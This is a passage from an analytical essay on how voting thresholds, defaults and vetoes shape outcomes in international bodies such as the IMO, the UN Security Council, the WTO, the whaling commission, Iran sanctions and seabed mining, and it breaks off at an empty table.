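The committee planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December 2026 if its regular meeting that week confirmed the date. A working group had met the week before, and Japan and Singapore led informal talks there and produced a summary. The group did not adopt the summary because some governments objected to recognising it formally. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites a University College London account that most of the governments that spoke still backed the plan's design.

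On the Monday, the IMO extended the regular meeting to the Friday, which used up the day set aside for the vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The special session was therefore not held, and governments neither adopted nor rejected the plan. Instead, they agreed an outline for a new text at the regular meeting. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces two sets of emissions targets with a single set, which would split in two at an unspecified date. It also lets shipping companies invest in clean projects, and possibly earn a return, whereas the original plan would have made them pay into a fund. Tonga put its "fundamental concern" about parts of the text on the record but did not stop the outline.

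Governments are due to negotiate the new text in April 2027 and could adopt it in October. The earliest start date has moved from 2027 to 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a result at the expense of unity could make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the checks that the rules would need (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Tom Pickerell saw a greater danger in governments trading away the plan's ambition "in pursuit of consensus" (World Resources Institute, 2026, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*).

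Both are plausible, but supporters had a more immediate reason for caution. They could not be sure of a two-thirds majority, and winning the vote would only have opened the ten-month period for objections. By then, Liberia and Panama had joined proposals for major revisions. If they and a few other states with large fleets had objected during that period, the plan would have failed despite its majority.

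### Abstaining in the Security Council

At the IMO, governments changed the written rule so that silence would no longer stop an amendment. The UN Security Council made a similar change without rewording its rule. Its 15 members include five permanent ones: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, non-procedural decisions need nine yes votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". This most naturally means that all five must vote yes, and the French text, which refers to the votes of all the permanent members, supports that reading. On that reading, a permanent member that abstained would block a resolution.

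The Council began to treat abstention differently almost at once. In April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain because a no vote would have defeated it. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said that nobody should treat the abstention as a precedent. Other permanent members soon abstained on other matters, successive Council presidents declared the resolutions adopted, and the practice became routine.

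South Africa challenged the practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto. In July 1970 the Security Council asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, about the legal consequences of South Africa's occupation of Namibia. Twelve members voted for the request and none against, but Poland and two permanent members, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, abstained. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because the two permanent members had not voted for it.

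The Court rejected this argument in its advisory opinion of 21 June 1971, relying on the Council's long practice. Council presidents, in their rulings, and members, especially the permanent ones, had consistently treated voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution. The Court reasoned that abstaining does not signal an objection, and that a permanent member need only vote no to block a resolution. It added that the practice had continued after governments amended Article 27 in 1965, and that UN members had generally accepted it.

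The Court's argument is stronger on practice than on the text, and the Court spent little time on the word "concurring". But the permanent members had the most reason to complain, and the practice took no power from them. Each could still block a resolution, and could now also let one pass without endorsing it. South Africa was trying to use a protection that the permanent members had chosen to read narrowly. The African and ACP groups make a similar argument when they claim that constant practice has settled how the WTO decides, although there the practice strengthens the lone objector.

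A Council resolution now needs at least nine yes votes and no vote against it from a permanent member. An abstention by a permanent member doesn't count toward the nine, but it doesn't block the resolution either. Before 1965 the Council had eleven members and needed seven yes votes, so at least one permanent member had to vote yes. Since then, the ten elected members have been able to pass a resolution without a yes vote from any permanent member. They did so in December 1973, on a peace conference for the Middle East, when four permanent members abstained and China took no part in the vote.

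Absence is harder to interpret than abstention. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, and in its absence the Council recommended military help for South Korea. Moscow called the decisions illegal. The Court's 1971 opinion dealt with voluntary abstention and did not settle whether absence counts the same way.

### Do groups decide better with a veto than with unanimity?

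The Council's rule lets a permanent member withhold its support without blocking a decision. The economists Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe studied whether separating withholding support from blocking leads to better decisions in a 2018 theoretical paper, *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*. They compare unanimity, where one missing yes defeats a reform, with majority rule plus a veto, where each member can vote for the reform, vote against it or veto it. Under majority rule plus a veto, the reform passes if a majority favours it and nobody vetoes it.

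Both rules let any member stop a reform that would hurt them. The rules differ for members who would not be hurt but have doubts. Suppose five members of a club are considering an air filter that is equally likely to work or to be useless, and all five want it only if it works. Each inspects it separately and judges it correctly seven times in ten. Under unanimity, if each votes according to what they saw, a working filter wins approval only when all five judge it correctly, which happens 17 per cent of the time.

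A sensible member would notice that, under unanimity, her vote matters only if the other four have said yes, and that if they have, the filter probably works whatever she thought she saw. This gives her a reason to say yes against her own judgment. But if everyone reasons this way, a yes is weaker evidence that the filter works. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked this out for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). By their reasoning, doubtful members of the club would say yes about 58 per cent of the time.

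| Rule | Working filter approved | Useless filter approved | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, members vote as they judge | 17% | Under 1% | 58% |
| Unanimity, members reason about the others' votes | 51% | 18% | 67% |
| Majority plus veto, nobody vetoes | 84% | 16% | 84% |

With strategic voters, unanimity approves fewer working filters and slightly more useless ones than majority plus a veto, although people usually defend unanimity as the cautious rule. Majority plus a veto does better because a doubtful member can vote no without single-handedly blocking the filter, so the votes reflect what people saw. If the filter's chemicals would make one member ill, she can still veto it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe prove that their majority-plus-veto rule does at least as well as unanimity in a broad range of settings, and often better.

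*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2017) tested the idea in an experiment. Participants received private, unreliable clues about which of two options was correct, then voted in groups under either unanimity rule or majority rule with a veto. Groups that used majority rule with a veto made better decisions, as the theory predicted. Most participants voted roughly as the model's strategic voters would, but less sophisticated ones did not. The paper concludes that, because of these participants, the way a unanimous rule is presented may affect how well it works. That matters to any body choosing between labels such as "no", "abstain" and "veto".

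Negotiations between governments are very different from this experiment. In the basic model, members vote once, at the same time, on a fixed proposal, while diplomats talk for years and rewrite the text. If members honestly share what they know before voting, unanimity loses much of its disadvantage. The model also assumes that members veto only what would harm them. Governments may veto a proposal to win a concession on another subject, or hold back a veto because a stronger country has threatened them, as the United States threatened supporters of the shipping plan. Finally, the theory assumes that a group wants to adopt only reforms that leave no member worse off. A group that would accept harm to a few members to prevent much greater harm to the rest has no reason to give every member a veto.

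## Who holds the veto when a ban is imposed, renewed or lifted?

The voting rule sets how many members it takes to block a decision about a ban, and the default outcome determines which side benefits if they block it.

### The smallest blocking group

Suppose a group has n members and a proposal needs q yes votes. If b members withhold a yes vote, at most n − b can vote yes. The proposal fails when n − b is less than q, which means b is greater than n − q, so the smallest blocking group has n − q + 1 members.

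If every member must agree, any one member can block a decision. The same is true under objection-based consensus, except that the member has to state its objection. If a body the size of the WTO required three quarters of its 166 members to agree, 125 would have to do so and 42 could block. Where abstentions do not count, the number needed to block depends on how many members vote. Under a three-quarters rule, opponents can then block a decision by casting more than one no vote for every three yes votes.

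The table adds these numbers to the three decisions that the smoking club faced.

| Decision | If members deadlock | Who gains from deadlock | Blockers needed under consensus | Blockers needed if three quarters of 166 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impose a ban | There is no ban | Opponents of the ban | 1 | 42 |
| Renew a ban that has an end date | The ban lapses | Opponents of the ban | 1 | 42 |
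| Lift a ban that has no end date | The ban stays | Supporters of the ban | 1 | 42 |

A treaty can reverse the rule in any of these rows by adopting reverse consensus, under which a measure takes effect unless every member agrees to stop it.

A ban with an end date lapses the first time opponents block its renewal. If a ban comes up for renewal every two years, and each renewal independently has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the ban has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals over twenty years. Opponents of a ban with no end date can also try as often as they like, but in the three-quarters example they need 125 votes to lift it, whereas 42 would have been enough to stop a renewal.

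### How the default affects bargaining

A smoker who can hold out for a heated balcony benefits from an effect that the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal worked out in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed default level, called the reversion point. The official wants the largest budget that voters will accept.

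Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes spending too much and too little equally. If rejecting a proposal means spending 80, she will accept anything from 80 to 120. If rejecting it means spending 40, she will accept anything from 40 to 160. In general, a voter who wants m and faces a default of r will accept any proposal that is no further from m than r is, so she accepts a wider range of proposals when the default is worse for her.

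The same reasoning applies to the length of a ban. If a ban would lapse in a deadlock, a government that would like to renew it for two years should accept a renewal of up to four. If the ban would instead continue forever, the same government should accept an end date thirty years away. It has a veto in both cases, but using it makes sense only when the result of a deadlock suits it reasonably well.

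In the model, only the official decides which options voters can choose from. But governments can make counter-offers and trade concessions on other subjects, so the model is a better guide to which side will concede than to how much.

### The moratorium on e-commerce duties

On 20 May 1998, WTO ministers declared that members would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", such as software downloads. This became known as the e-commerce moratorium. Members never made it permanent (Jose 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*) and had to renew it by consensus, usually at the ministerial conferences held about every two years. It was also a political commitment, so no government could bring a WTO dispute simply because another had broken it.

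Renewal was easy at first, because few products crossed borders digitally and the commitment cost governments little. As digital trade grew, several developing countries came to see the commitment as a loss of tariff revenue and policy freedom. Because renewal needed everyone's consent, they could also bargain regularly. In 2022 a group that included India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to block renewal, and members reached agreement only in the last days of the conference.

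The 2022 decision was the first with an explicit expiry clause, under which the moratorium would end by 31 March 2024 unless ministers or the General Council extended it. In 2024 ministers extended it until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and added that it "will expire on that date", as quoted by Third World Network, an advocacy group focused on developing countries' interests. They did not mention a further extension. Members could still agree on one, but the moratorium would end if they did not.

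Before the March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, the United States and its co-sponsors proposed making the moratorium permanent, while Brazil and the ACP group proposed extending it until the following conference. The United States later gave up on making it permanent, and India and South Africa stopped insisting that the moratorium end. The last draft would have kept it until 31 December 2030, with a review after four years. Brazil and Türkiye would not accept more than two years, and the conference closed early on 30 March without agreement.

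Brazil proposed continuing the talks in Geneva, and members accepted. A moratorium with no end date would have stayed in force during the talks, but this one expired the next day.

The timetable made a deadlock more likely. Cameroon, which hosted the conference, later wrote that most ministers generally leave after two days, before members take decisions, and that this had happened at each of the last four conferences. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) reprints the passage and adds that members regularly try and fail to organise these meetings better.

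### Who blocked the renewal?

The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) describes an agreement among 164 members that Brazil and Türkiye blocked. The 164 are all the members except the two objectors, so they include any government that stayed silent. Among them, Colombia, Bangladesh and India wanted to tie any extension to a second moratorium, on certain complaints about intellectual property, which was also about to expire. Fewer than 164 governments might therefore have voted for the draft on its own.

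*MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations* (Goh, 2026), written for Third World Network, blames the United States for the deadlock. Goh relies largely on unnamed participants from Africa, South America and Asia, who said that Washington had tied progress on other subjects to the moratorium. Goh also reports that Washington apparently told African governments it would renew their trade preferences only if they agreed to make the moratorium permanent. *WTO MC14* (2026), from the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, likewise attributes the deadlock to Washington's refusal to settle for a short extension.

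Brazil gave three reasons for rejecting the draft: five years would break with the practice of two-year renewals, members had still not defined "electronic transmissions", and a longer commitment would restrict developing countries' digital policies. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*, Brazil also demanded progress on agriculture in exchange for its support.

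Most accounts say Brazil insisted on a two-year extension. *US vows to seek WTO alternatives* (2026), a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, describes a later Brazilian offer of four years with a review midway, which did not win enough support. If this is right, Brazil and the United States ended up about a year apart on length, although they probably disagreed about what the review could do.

The two accounts of who was to blame are about different proposals. Brazil and Türkiye blocked an extension of nearly five years, and the United States refused a two-year extension. In its own press release, the United States complains that the WTO could not extend the moratorium "for longer than two years", which suggests that a shorter extension was available. Each side could block the other's proposal, but because the moratorium had an end date, those willing to let it lapse had less to lose from a stalemate.

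By Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning, the United States should have accepted the two-year extension, since it wanted the moratorium most. William Reinsch, a trade specialist, makes a similar point in *World Trade Organization Ministerial Post-Mortem*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He accepts that the United States had reason to reject an extension much shorter than it wanted, but points out that it ended up with nothing. He suggests that it also wanted to avoid fighting for renewal every two years.

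The United States had another reason to take the risk. By its own account, dozens of countries, including nearly all its major trading partners, had already promised not to put tariffs on American digital transmissions, so a lapse at the WTO would not remove all its protection. Keith Rockwell, a former WTO director, told Reuters that Brazil's attempt to win concessions on agriculture had failed because the United States no longer cared enough about the organisation to "have swallowed hard and taken a hit". Brazil's veto gave it less bargaining power than it would have had against a government with no alternative.

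### Had it lapsed before, and is it back?

Reuters wrongly described the 2026 lapse as the first in 28 years. Jose identifies two earlier lapses, after the Seattle conference of 1999 and the Cancún conference of 2003. Members extended the moratorium retrospectively at Doha in 2001 and renewed it again through a General Council decision in August 2004. *Factsheet Moratorium on tariffs on e transactions*, from the American consumer group Public Citizen, gives the same two gaps, but Jose cites Public Citizen, so the two sources are not independent. Hogan Lovells' *MC14*, a law firm note, mentions only the gap from 1999 to 2001.

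The earlier lapses happened because the Seattle and Cancún conferences collapsed over other matters before the moratorium was renewed. In 2026, members disagreed about the moratorium itself.

Members have not restored the moratorium for the whole WTO. At the General Council on 6 May 2026, Türkiye said that it would no longer block the longer extension, and delegates applauded. Brazil was then the only known objector, but one objector was still enough to block the extension. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that Brazil apparently did not speak and that the new chair had made no progress in her consultations. The EU was more hopeful and told the meeting that members were "getting closer" (European Union, *EU Statement at the General Council meeting, 6-7 May 2026*, 2026). McLoone reported that the moratorium was still lapsed in October.

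Agreements among smaller groups have replaced part of the ban. From 8 May 2026, 23 members, including the United States, promised not to impose the duties on one another. Participants in the separate agreement on electronic commerce, which do not include the United States, made a similar promise. Governments outside these groups can charge duties unless another treaty prevents them.

Perhaps few members will impose customs duties on electronic transmissions soon. None did while the moratorium was in force, and Jose thinks practical difficulties probably deterred them more than the commitment did. Reinsch is more concerned, because some countries already have a mechanism for collecting the duties and had been waiting to see whether the moratorium would continue.

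### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, created under a 1946 convention, can change catch limits only with three quarters of the votes cast. On 23 July 1982 its members voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set the limits for commercial whaling at zero from 1986. The ban has no end date, so lifting it also takes three quarters of the votes cast.

The ban needed a three-quarters majority and passed by 25 votes to 7, or 78 per cent of the votes cast. Any two of the five governments that abstained could have defeated it by voting no, because 25 votes would have been less than three quarters of the 34 cast.

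Supporters presented the ban as provisional, and its wording partly supports that description. The commission promised to keep it under review "based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects on whale stocks and "consider modification" of it. But the ban had no expiry date. The zero limits applied to the 1986 season "and thereafter". Members had promised only to consider other limits, and setting them would take another three-quarters vote.

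The commission's scientific committee developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales hunters could take, and the commission accepted it in 1994. But the commission would not use the method until members also agreed on rules for inspection and monitoring, and talks on those rules broke down in the 2000s. Governments that opposed all commercial whaling had no reason to hurry, because the ban stayed in force without an agreement.

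In 2006 supporters of whaling won a vote of 33 to 32 on a resolution that called the moratorium no longer necessary. The resolution needed only a simple majority, but it changed no catch limits. Lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, so 17 governments could have blocked it. In 2018 Japan proposed allowing limited commercial whaling and lost by 41 to 27.

A government can also escape the whaling ban by objecting to it, because the convention exempts members from a new catch limit if they object within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so after the 1982 vote. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan withdrew its own later in the 1980s, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing waters. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

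Iceland, which had not objected in time, left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan had given up its objection but continued to catch whales under scientific permits. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The blocking group could keep the ban in force but could not stop these governments from leaving.

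Opt-outs also give a ban's supporters more reason to compromise. Deadlock kept the whaling ban in place, but it also let some whaling continue. In 2010 the commission's chair proposed a ten-year compromise that would have allowed limited catches by Japan, Norway and Iceland under the commission's control, and the United States was among the anti-whaling governments willing to discuss it. Members failed to agree, so the ban and its gaps remained.

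### Is an equal threshold neutral?

The whaling convention requires three quarters of the votes to impose a ban or to lift one. This looks even-handed, and one might reasonably tell members who lost the 1982 vote to win the same majority for lifting the ban.

Suppose a body has 100 members, all of whom vote, and needs 75 votes to impose a ban and 75 to lift one. When between 26 and 74 members support a ban, the existing arrangement continues. If there is no ban and support rises from 60 to 76 for one meeting, the body can impose one. The ban then stays in place when support falls back to 60, the level at which members could not have imposed it.

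Requiring the same very large majority to adopt and to lift a ban therefore favours whichever side last had such a majority. Before the first vote, it favours the ban's opponents, who don't need to win a vote to keep the default of no ban. In the whaling votes, for example, the 33 governments that called the ban unnecessary in 2006 were too few to lift it, and the 41 that defended it in 2018 would have been too few to adopt it.

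A group could stop past decisions from affecting whether a ban is in force by letting the smallest blocking group, 26 members in the body of 100, lift it. The ban would then be in force only while at least 75 members supported it. This would be equivalent to putting the ban up for renewal at every meeting, so the 26 would get their way against the other 74. Simple majority in both directions would treat the sides more equally, but one or two changed votes could then end a ban.

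There may be good reasons to make a ban harder to lift than to impose. If hunters wipe out a species, no later vote can bring it back, whereas a government that wrongly keeps a ban can still lift it and compensate the whalers. Supporters of a superintelligence ban can make the same argument. It becomes weaker as the danger recedes. A whaling country whose local stock has recovered can fairly ask why its opponents should still benefit from a default they won when stocks were low.

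Even when the thresholds are equal, the membership can also change. Any government can join the whaling convention, and both camps encouraged sympathetic countries to do so. In 1982, 37 governments took part in the vote on the ban, and in 2006, 66 took part in the vote on the resolution. Under a three-quarters rule, each new member that votes to keep the ban cancels out three that vote to lift it.

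## Can a treaty give the veto to the other side?

The whaling convention requires the same majority to impose a ban as to lift one. A treaty can instead let a measure take effect automatically unless enough members vote to stop it. The founders of the smoking club could have written a rule that once any member reports that smoke is making them ill, the room becomes smoke-free after 30 days unless all ten members vote to prevent it. The member with asthma could then get a ban without anyone else's agreement, by reporting the smoke and refusing to vote against the ban.

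Every member of such a group still has a veto, but can now use it to keep the ban in place. Governments have written similar clauses into trade law, sanctions and deep-sea mining rules, and into the 1987 Montreal Protocol for one of its cuts in chlorofluorocarbons. The clauses rarely cover every decision that a measure depends on, and governments that lose a veto over one decision have often found one over a related decision.

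### Trade disputes before and after 1995

When one government complains that another has broken trade rules and talks between them fail, a panel hears the case and writes a report. The report binds the two sides only once the full membership adopts it. Under the GATT, members adopted reports by ordinary consensus and both sides took part in the decision, so the losing side could block the ruling against it.

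The United States blocked one panel report five times, according to the Geneva journalist Raghavan (1989) in *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law*. The European Economic Community, forerunner of the EU, had brought the case, and the panel had found that an American law on patents and similar rights discriminated against imports. The United States let the report through in November 1989. Raghavan (1993) wrote that governments could get a panel more or less automatically, but that the losing government frequently blocked the panel's report. *Arrested Norm Development*, a study of how trade rulings and trade negotiations interact, recounts that even the Community conceded in 1988 that a party's veto over its own case might seem "illogical".

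The WTO's founders reversed the rule. Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* keeps ordinary consensus for the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, unless another article provides otherwise. Several articles do, and they cover a dispute from start to finish:

| Decision | Article | Deadline | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
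| Set up a panel | 6.1 | The meeting after the one where the request first appears | Consensus against it |
| Adopt a panel's report | 16.4 | 60 days after members receive it | Consensus against it, or an appeal |
| Adopt an appeal report | 17.14 | 30 days after members receive it | Consensus against it |
| Authorise retaliation | 22.6 and 22.7 | 30 days after the time allowed for compliance, or after arbitration if the sides dispute the terms | Consensus against it |

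Members can reject a report only by consensus, which has to include the government that won, so that government can save the report with a single objection. Members have never rejected a report this way. By the end of June 2003 they had adopted 89 reports, 77 of which had found at least one breach of WTO rules, so in most cases some government would have had a reason to block adoption.

The accused government can still delay a case. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on new American tariffs, and the United States objected. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that the Dispute Settlement Body agreed to return to the matter if a member wished. If Brazil puts its request on the next agenda, the American objection will not block the panel unless Brazil joins it.

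Members can also extend the deadlines by agreement. The panel report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles went to members on 28 July 2026, so the 60 days ran out in September. In November, China and Türkiye asked for another extension, until 17 December, and the body agreed. This was an ordinary decision, so any one member present could have blocked it.

Before the reversal, a government that thought a GATT panel had misread the rules could keep the report from taking effect. At the WTO, a mistaken ruling takes effect as easily as a sound one. Members can correct the judges' reading afterwards, for instance through a binding interpretation, but *Arrested Norm Development* finds that this kind of exchange between members and judges has failed in the past.

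### How one member stopped the appeals

Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven judges, three of whom hear each case. Article 17.2 gives each judge a four-year term, renewable once, and requires members to fill vacancies "as they arise". It does not reverse the consensus rule for appointments, so Article 2.4 applies and one objection can block an appointment. Members cannot resort to a vote, as they could elsewhere in the WTO, because a footnote to the Marrakesh Agreement binds the Dispute Settlement Body to Article 2.4.

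From 2017 the United States refused to agree to start choosing new judges for the WTO's Appellate Body. The sitting judges' terms kept expiring, and after 10 December 2019 only one judge was left, two short of the number needed to hear a case. The Appellate Body has no end date, but because its judges serve fixed terms, it was as easy to stop as a ban that needs renewing.

This gave the losing side back the veto it had under the GATT, which reverse consensus had removed. Under Article 16.4, members cannot consider a panel's report for adoption until any appeal is complete, and an appeal to a body without judges is never complete. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The WTO's director of legal affairs has counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

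The same official said that many losing governments had chosen not to appeal so that their disputes could move on to compliance. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members had also brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began. Okonjo-Iweala, the Director-General, used this to rebut the "myth" that the system had stopped working, though she accepted that people were right to worry about the void. New complaints show that governments still value a panel's findings, or the chance to settle while a panel is working, but not that a government determined to resist will comply.

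In November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, presented the group's 102nd proposal to begin filling the vacancies. The United States refused again, arguing that the judges had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. It said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The 132 make up almost 80 per cent of the membership, but under Article 2.4 a majority of any size cannot override an objection.

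The American complaint and the reversal of 1995 are probably connected. A government that dislikes how judges read the rules can't block their reports and has little hope of rewriting the rules, but it can still block appointments. Reversing the appointments rule too, so that nominees took their seats unless everyone objected, would have protected the court, but it would also have left a dissatisfied government with few options short of ignoring rulings or leaving.

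Since 2020 a group of members has avoided the deadlock by using Article 25, which lets governments agree to arbitration, to hear appeals among themselves. The two sides promise in advance to abide by the arbitrator's award and then notify the other members. Nobody can block the award because members do not have to adopt it. Cambodia's entry brought the group to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The arrangement binds only those who join, and the United States has not. Members have also discussed making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void without new judges.

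### Sanctions on Iran

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, and the Council agreed to lift the sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to bring them back if Iran broke the deal, but under the usual rule Russia or China could have vetoed their return. Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), solved this by changing the question the Council would vote on. Paragraphs 11 to 13 set out the procedure, which became known as snapback:

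1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it "believes" to be significant non-performance.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.
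4. If the notifying state reports before then that the problem is resolved, the sanctions stay lifted.

A resolution to keep sanctions lifted needs nine votes and no veto, like any other. The United Kingdom alone could defeat it, even if the other fourteen members voted for it. Russia and China had the same veto, but they couldn't use it to keep sanctions lifted because that required a resolution to pass.

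The resolution contained a second default that favoured Iran. Under paragraph 8, the whole arrangement would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day, and the sanctions could then no longer return this way. Governments that wanted the sanctions gone could get their way by waiting, provided that nobody sent a notification in time. Paragraph 16 set a similar default for nuclear trade with Iran. Sales recommended by the commission that oversaw the deal would count as approved unless the Council rejected them within five working days, so any permanent member could protect a sale with its veto.

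The United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after it had left the nuclear deal. It pointed out that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal still named it as a participant. Nearly all the other Council members replied that a government could not leave the deal and keep its right to enforce it. The Council's president took no action, and most governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted.

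France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the nuclear deal with Iran. They sent their notification on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. Germany could start the process although it had no seat on the Council. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* gives the result as four in favour, nine against and two abstentions. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted yes. The resolution was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto.

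Russia and China then proposed to postpone the October expiry by six months. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025), the proposal failed on 26 September by the same vote count. The American delegate said the sanctions would return the following evening. Russia's delegate replied, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

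Russia argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had no legal or procedural grounds for using the mechanism. China pointed to serious disagreement within the Council about whether they had validly invoked it, and blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. The British delegate answered that the resolution required only a notification. The text supports her on this point, because the test is what the notifying state believes, and the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures for resolving disputes. But it does not settle whether a state accused of breaking the deal can invoke the mechanism, or give anyone the power to decide. Russia and China, both permanent members, could therefore go on denying that the sanctions existed.

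A year later, Russia and China were using their ordinary vetoes against the bodies that enforce the sanctions. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the committee overseeing the sanctions had not met since the Council re-established it. By August 2026, the dispute had spread to the Council's other committees, and members had still not agreed on who would lead them that year (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). Russia and China also rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts that would investigate violations.

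On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the mandate of the UN expert panel monitoring the Iran sanctions, which eleven members supported. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) quotes the British ambassador as saying that the sanctions "remain fully in force". On her reading of the law, the restored sanctions have no end date, and any of the three Western permanent members can veto a resolution to lift them. The panel's mandate did have an end date, so Russia and China could end it by blocking the extension. Each side now benefits from deadlock on a different decision, which leaves the sanctions in place without UN experts to report on who breaks them.

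### Taking a name off the counter-terrorism list

The Security Council also keeps a list of people and organisations that it links to Al-Qaida and Islamic State. All UN members must freeze the assets of everyone listed and bar the individuals from travelling. A committee with the same 15 members as the Council manages the list by consensus, so at first a single government could keep somebody on it indefinitely. Courts began to object that listed people had no fair hearing. The most prominent objection came from the EU's top court in 2008, in a case brought by the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi.

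In 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal and reports to the committee. At first the Ombudsperson had no power over the outcome. Paragraph 23 of Resolution 1989, adopted in June 2011, changed the default. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions on that person end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless the committee decides by consensus to keep them. One member that accepts the recommendation can prevent that consensus, even if the other 14 want to keep the sanctions.

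The rule favors only removal. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays there unless the committee agrees by ordinary consensus to remove it. The same resolution gives a similar power to the government that proposed the listing. If that government asks for removal, the sanctions lapse after 60 days unless everyone on the committee agrees to keep them.

Paragraph 23 also gives each of the five permanent members a formal power to keep a name on the list against the Ombudsperson's advice. If the committee cannot reach consensus, any member can have the question sent to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto a resolution to remove the name. The sanctions continue until the Council decides. The published record up to the mid-2020s shows no case in which a permanent member used this power. They may be deterred by having to override an independent finding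 publicly and answer a written report.

### Seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority's council needs consensus to adopt mining rules, but not to approve individual plans to explore or mine the seabed. A commission of experts first reviews each plan, and if it recommends approval, the council's 36 members must approve the plan unless they vote to reject it. This rule comes from section 3, paragraph 11, of the annex to the 1994 agreement that revised the mining part of the Law of the Sea Convention. Governments made that revision largely to bring in industrial countries that disliked the original terms.

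The council can reject a plan only if two thirds of the members voting agree, including a majority in each of four chambers. Three of the chambers, one each for large consumers, investors and exporters of the minerals, have only four seats apiece. The fourth consists of the developing countries elected to the council's other seats. If the council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

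The chambers make rejection much harder than a two-thirds rule suggests. In a chamber of four, rejection needs three votes, so two members who vote against rejection can save a plan that the other 34 governments on the council want to stop. That is close to reverse consensus, under which one member would be enough. If the commission recommends against a plan, or makes no recommendation, the council can still approve it, but only through its ordinary procedure, which favors the plan's opponents. The commission's recommendation therefore matters a great deal, and the commission can decide by a simple majority when its members disagree.

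Opponents of mining can block the rules more easily, but the 1994 agreement limits that advantage too. Under section 1, paragraph 15, a state whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the council to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the plan.

The Pacific state of Nauru made such a request in June 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023, and the council had still not adopted rules when its July 2025 session ended. Governments disagree about whether the clause requires the council to approve a plan or lets it refuse after considering it. If the council must approve, a government that blocks the rules to prevent mining could end up with mining under incomplete rules.

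### A trigger, a deadline and someone entitled to act

All these designs have an event that starts the process, a date on which the measure takes effect if nobody stops it, and somebody with the right to set it going:

| Design | Who can start it | Deadline | What stops it | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
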